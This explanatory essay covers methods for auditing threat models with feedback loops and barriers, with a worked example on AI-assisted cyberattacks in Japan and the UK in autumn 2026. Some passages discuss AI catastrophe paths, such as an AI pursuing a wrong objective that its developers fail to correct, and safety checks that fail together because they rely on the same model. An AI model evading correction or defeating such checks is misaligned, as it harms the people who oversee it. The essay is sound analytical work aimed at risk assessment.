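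Safety engineers look for missing protections with tools such as the bow-tie diagram, which puts the event to avoid in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Lines connect the causes to the event and the event to the consequences, and the engineer draws barriers on these lines. For the theft of a customer database, the causes might include an out-of-date server and a stolen password, and the consequences might include fraud. Security updates and two-step login are barriers between the causes and the theft, while encryption and warnings to customers are barriers between the theft and the fraud.

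An ordinary bow-tie diagram is easy to read, but its lines run one way, so it omits feedback loops. For example, it doesn't show that a theft can supply passwords for the next theft, or that it can frighten a company into updating its servers.

System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, includes feedback. The engineer maps who controls what and what information each controller receives, then looks for control actions that could cause harm. A controller may fail to act, act when it is dangerous, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long. For a security update, these failures would be never installing it, installing a faulty one, installing it after the attack, or updating only half the servers.

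This method is good for finding delays and misleading signals, but it doesn't determine whether a correct action would be strong enough. Because it focuses on controllers, an analyst could also easily miss a response that nobody directs, such as the millions of separate decisions that reduced family size.

| Tool | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-adequacy test | Whether a wider model gives a different conclusion | Responses that nobody thinks of adding |
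| Loops that Matter | Which loops drive a simulation at a given time | Dormant loops, and loops outside the model |
| Bow-tie diagram | Missing barriers between a cause and its harm | Barriers that strengthen or weaken as the danger grows |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Late, missing or harmful control actions | The size of a response, and responses without a controller |

### A simulation of AI and regulation

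The team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp that simulated a pause in AI development had to go through several of these steps. Its model links AI capability, safety research, public harm and regulation. The main loops are:

- AI capability → (+) better research tools and more investment → (+) AI capability
- AI capability → (+) harm → (+) public grievance → (+) regulation → (−) AI capability
- AI capability → (+) industry lobbying → (−) regulation → (−) AI capability

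The loop through grievance is balancing and the other two are reinforcing, so regulation has to overcome both the growth of AI and the industry's resistance.

The clearest result comes from a smaller model of capability and whatever limits it. The following equations reproduce that result. Let C be capability and L the strength of the limit, with constants a and b:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

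Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap, C − L, changes at (a − b) times its own size. If b is smaller than a, the gap and capability both grow exponentially. If a and b are equal, the gap stays the same and capability rises in a straight line. If b is larger, the gap closes and capability levels off.

The team notes that only the ratio b/a affects the shape of the curve, while everything else affects its scale. For a threat model, the scale matters just as much. Before it levels off, capability rises by the starting gap divided by (b/a − 1). When b is twice a, that is one starting gap, but when b is only 10% larger than a, it is ten. Regulation could therefore stop AI's growth after it had become dangerous. The equations also include no delay, although the team found that harm leads to regulation through many steps, each of which takes time and weakens the pressure.

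Most of the numbers in the full model are judgements, and the team hasn't yet tested how much changing them would change the results. The team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. Many of the model's assumptions break down at that point, which is where many catastrophe narratives only begin. When a simulation gave an implausible result, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. That can expose mistakes, but it also means that a plausible result isn't independent evidence.

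The members say they learned most from building the model because they had to define ideas they had left vague, which seems right. The diagram is a useful list of things to argue about, but nobody should use the curves as forecasts.

### An analysis of barriers

By contrast, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide a path to catastrophe into steps without assigning numbers, and ask what could stop the process at each step. In their example of an AI that pursues the wrong objective, catastrophe requires that its developers fail to correct the objective, that tests miss the danger or managers ignore it, and that the restrictions on the AI be too weak. Governance and emergency intervention must then fail as well. The outcome is permanent only if recovery also fails.

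Each step in a threat model needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a huge disaster doesn't show that humanity could never recover from it. Giving evidence for each step would improve many threat models, including those that describe the early steps in detail and pass quickly over the last.

The warning about barriers that fail together is especially useful. Suppose six barriers each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all six fail together once in a million cases. Adding a 1% chance of a single event that disables all of them raises the risk to about 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher. Several safety checks that rely on the same AI model could fail in this way.

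A list of barriers still needs the rest of the record in step 3. A fixed restriction on an AI's internet access and a regulator who gets stricter after each incident are both barriers, but only the regulator is a stabilizer. An auditor needs to know how quickly the regulator reacts and how much the stricter rules achieve.

### Can a language model draw the loops?

Drawing diagrams by hand is slow, so an author might ask an AI to do it. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on this. In 24 of the tests, a model had to identify causal links and their signs from a description that used made-up nouns, so that it couldn't rely on what it already knew.

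The language models passed 141 of the 264 attempts, or 53%. (The paper's text gives an average of 49.6%, which doesn't match its table.) Of the 123 failures, 60 involved only sign errors. GPT-4o found every link but failed 14 tests, always because it marked links in sentences of the form "the less of this, the fewer of that" as negative instead of positive.

One such mistake can reverse a conclusion. If a language model wrongly puts a minus sign between household income and company sales in the layoff loop, the loop has three minus signs instead of two, and a downward spiral looks like a stabilizer.

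In another 18 tests, Schoenberg and colleagues asked for diagrams of the American Revolution and of road rage with a given number of variables or loops. In 40 of the 66 failures, the diagram had too few loops. For an audit, a missing loop is worse than a wrong sign on a link, because a person can check the sign on the page but may never notice the missing loop.

All of these language models date from early 2025 or before. Two of them copied every link correctly, and much more capable models have since replaced them, so sign errors are probably rarer now. But even a perfect score on the made-up nouns would show only that a model can copy links somebody has described, not that it can find a stabilizer an author has left out.

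### Worked example: cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Companies in Japan reported fewer than 200 leaks of personal data through hacking in each month from April to June 2026. They reported 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. These figures come from a table by Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*. The daily rate in October was about nine times the spring rate. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 for the previous fiscal year.

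The count is preliminary and leaves out most banks and telecoms companies. It can also include an incident twice when a company and its contractor both report it. The table doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, though *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using cheap AI models and software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

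Suppose someone concludes that successful attacks will keep multiplying throughout 2027. The argument needs a loop like the first of these, and the second works against it:

- breaches → (+) attackers' money and stolen passwords → (+) attacks → (+) breaches
- breaches → (+) alarm → (+) repairs → (−) breaches

The evidence for the reinforcing loop is weak. Cheaper tools could have caused a single jump, after which attacks would stay high without accelerating. One surge fits both explanations, so the author should say which later figures would distinguish them.

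| Explained | Taken as given | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, breaches, attackers' income, repairs | The abilities of AI models, the availability of open models, the amount of software in use | Cyberattacks during a war, attacks that an AI starts on its own |

Serious breaches could lead governments to restrict the release of new AI models, which would move the models' abilities from "given" to "explained" and add another stabilizer.

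The next table gives the record for five stabilizers. The signs of failure are suggestions for June 2027.

| | Patching | AI-assisted defence | Model access rules | Insurance | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | News of a flaw | Odd activity on a network | Suspicious use of an AI account | Claims from customers | Reports from victims |
| Who acts | Software suppliers, then every user | Security teams | AI companies and governments | Insurers | Police and prosecutors |
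| Delay | Hours to months | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps a year, if prices change at renewal | Unknown |
| Strength | Potentially high against old flaws | Unknown | Unknown, probably low | Unknown | Unknown |
| Limit | Staff time and outsourced services | Immature tools | Open models and illegal resellers | Companies without cover | Attackers whom a state protects |
| What would disable it | Attacks that come before the fix | Quieter attacks | Open models as capable as restricted ones | Insurers refusing to cover such attacks | Countries refusing to cooperate |
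| Sign of failure | Old flaws still cause as many breaches | Break-ins take longer to notice | Restrictions don't reduce attacks | Insured companies make no more repairs than others | Attacks continue at the same rate after arrests |

#### Patching

Patching means installing a supplier's fix for a flaw in its software. The best evidence that this kind of stabilizer could be strong is the NCSC's statement that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But good practice includes more than patching, such as finding and cancelling forgotten digital keys. Prevention also depends on organisations doing this work, and the statement includes no estimate of how many will.

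AI helps suppliers find flaws too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. A fix protects only those who install it, so faster discovery can overload the staff who install the fixes.

Attackers are getting faster too. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, warns that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Suppose (with invented figures) that a company installs each fix after 30 days. If attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts those 20 days to two, the company is exposed for 28. Patching has become a much weaker stabilizer, although the company patches as quickly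 as before.

Nor can a company patch a supplier's computers. In a November survey of Japanese breaches, 52 of 237 cases came through outsourced services such as email distribution, compared with fewer than 10 a month until the summer, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). An attack on one provider, Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. (The survey and the commission count different things, so 237 in November doesn't mean that attacks had fallen since October.)

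Governments can push companies to do better, but that adds another delay. The commission drafted stronger security guidance on 28 October and invited comments until 27 November, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *個人情報保護委、安全管理の「手法の例示」に多要素認証など追加へ 意見募集を開始* (2026). Even the consultation did not end until eight weeks after the surge began.

#### The other four stabilizers

The AI-assisted attacks are noisy, so for now AI-assisted defences can detect them easily. However, Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't reliable enough yet. An attacker's AI can fail a hundred times with little consequence, but a defender's AI can do harm by wrongly shutting down a hospital's network. Britain's planned national AI-powered "Cyber Shield", announced in July according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National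 Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, can't stop attacks until it is running.

Model access rules let an AI company close the account of a customer who uses its models for crime. They do little to stop someone who downloads an open model or buys access from an illegal reseller. The NCSC names both as sources of the cheap models behind the attacks. The rules would matter more if the best open models were much less useful to attackers than the restricted ones.

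Insurers could charge companies with poor security more or refuse to cover them. It is unknown whether they are doing so quickly enough to affect these attacks. Insurance could also discourage repairs if managers relax because the insurer will pay.

The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of the attack programs. A warning can help defenders, but police can rarely arrest someone whose own government sponsored the attack.

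#### Removing and restoring each one

With so many unknowns, step 4 can only show which of them matter most. Suppose that every 100 breaches would lead to 120 more if nobody responded, a loop gain of 1.2. Suppose too that patching takes 0.3 off the gain, AI-assisted defence 0.1, and the remaining three 0.05 each. All of these numbers are invented. The loop-gain rule then gives:

| Stabilizers removed | Gain | Total breaches per original breach |
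|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| Access rules, insurance or policing | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| AI-assisted defence | 0.75 | 4 |
| Patching | 0.95 | 20 |
| Patching and any one of the others | 1.00 or more | No limit |

Removing any single stabilizer leaves the total finite, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that the rise must level off. But if patching and policing are both removed, the rise no longer has to level off. Any two stabilizers that one event could disable are worth testing together.

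The sum also treats the stabilizers as separate, which they aren't. Insurance works partly by making customers install patches, so some of its 0.05 may already be counted in the 0.3 for patching.

In this example, the most useful next measurement is how quickly companies are repairing old weaknesses. A better estimate of the effect of policing would change the model's conclusions much less.

### False precision

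Numbers such as 0.3 can look like measurements once they are in a table. An author can reduce this danger by giving ranges and reporting only whether the conclusion holds across them. If patching takes 0.1 off the gain instead of 0.3, the net gain is 0.85 and breaches still level off, at 6.7 times the original number. If the starting gain is 1.6 instead of 1.2, breaches don't level off even with all five stabilizers working. So nobody can rule out continued growth without knowing more about the starting gain.

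Someone who writes "companies will adapt" without giving numbers is still guessing how strong the response will be and how long it will take, but readers can't tell what the guesses are. Where there is no basis even for a range, "unknown" is the right entry.

### Endless lists

A threat model needs only the feedback loops that could change its conclusion. Critics can always think of another loop, but most loops in a large model overlap. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020) reports that Forrester's model of a city contains 43,722,744 loops, too many for any reader to check.

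The AI Safety Camp team sensibly limited its model to quantities that helped complete an important feedback loop, were relevant to limiting AI, and had research behind them. If a stabilizer wouldn't change the conclusion even at its greatest plausible strength, alone or together with the others, an auditor can explain why in one line and stop there.

The research requirement needs some care, because new dangers may provoke responses that nobody has studied. It is better to list such a response and mark its strength as unknown than to leave it out.

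### Stabilizers as an excuse

A politician could read the list of five stabilizers and decide that cyberattacks will subside on their own. This is the most serious objection to listing them, because some stabilizers work only if people remain worried. If every manager assumes that other companies' patches will discourage attackers, fewer managers will pay for their own.

This excuse is harder to use when the record lists who has to act. A government can't cite policing as a reason not to worry while cutting the budget for cybercrime investigators. The NCSC says good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks, which is reassuring only for organisations that follow it.

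Optimistic forecasts should meet the same standard as pessimistic ones. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss the objection that institutions will adapt to AI as they did to aviation and medicine. They accept that institutions can learn, but point out that an institution can improve and still fall behind. An optimist who relies on adaptation therefore has to say which institution will act, on what signal, how soon, and what would stop it from acting.

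For the attacks in Japan, such a forecast could be that breach reports will fall below 300 a month by June 2027, because companies will repair old weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them. The writer should add that the forecast will fail if attackers switch to new flaws or if most breaches come through suppliers. In June anyone could check the total, and the causes of the breaches would show whether the repairs had worked.
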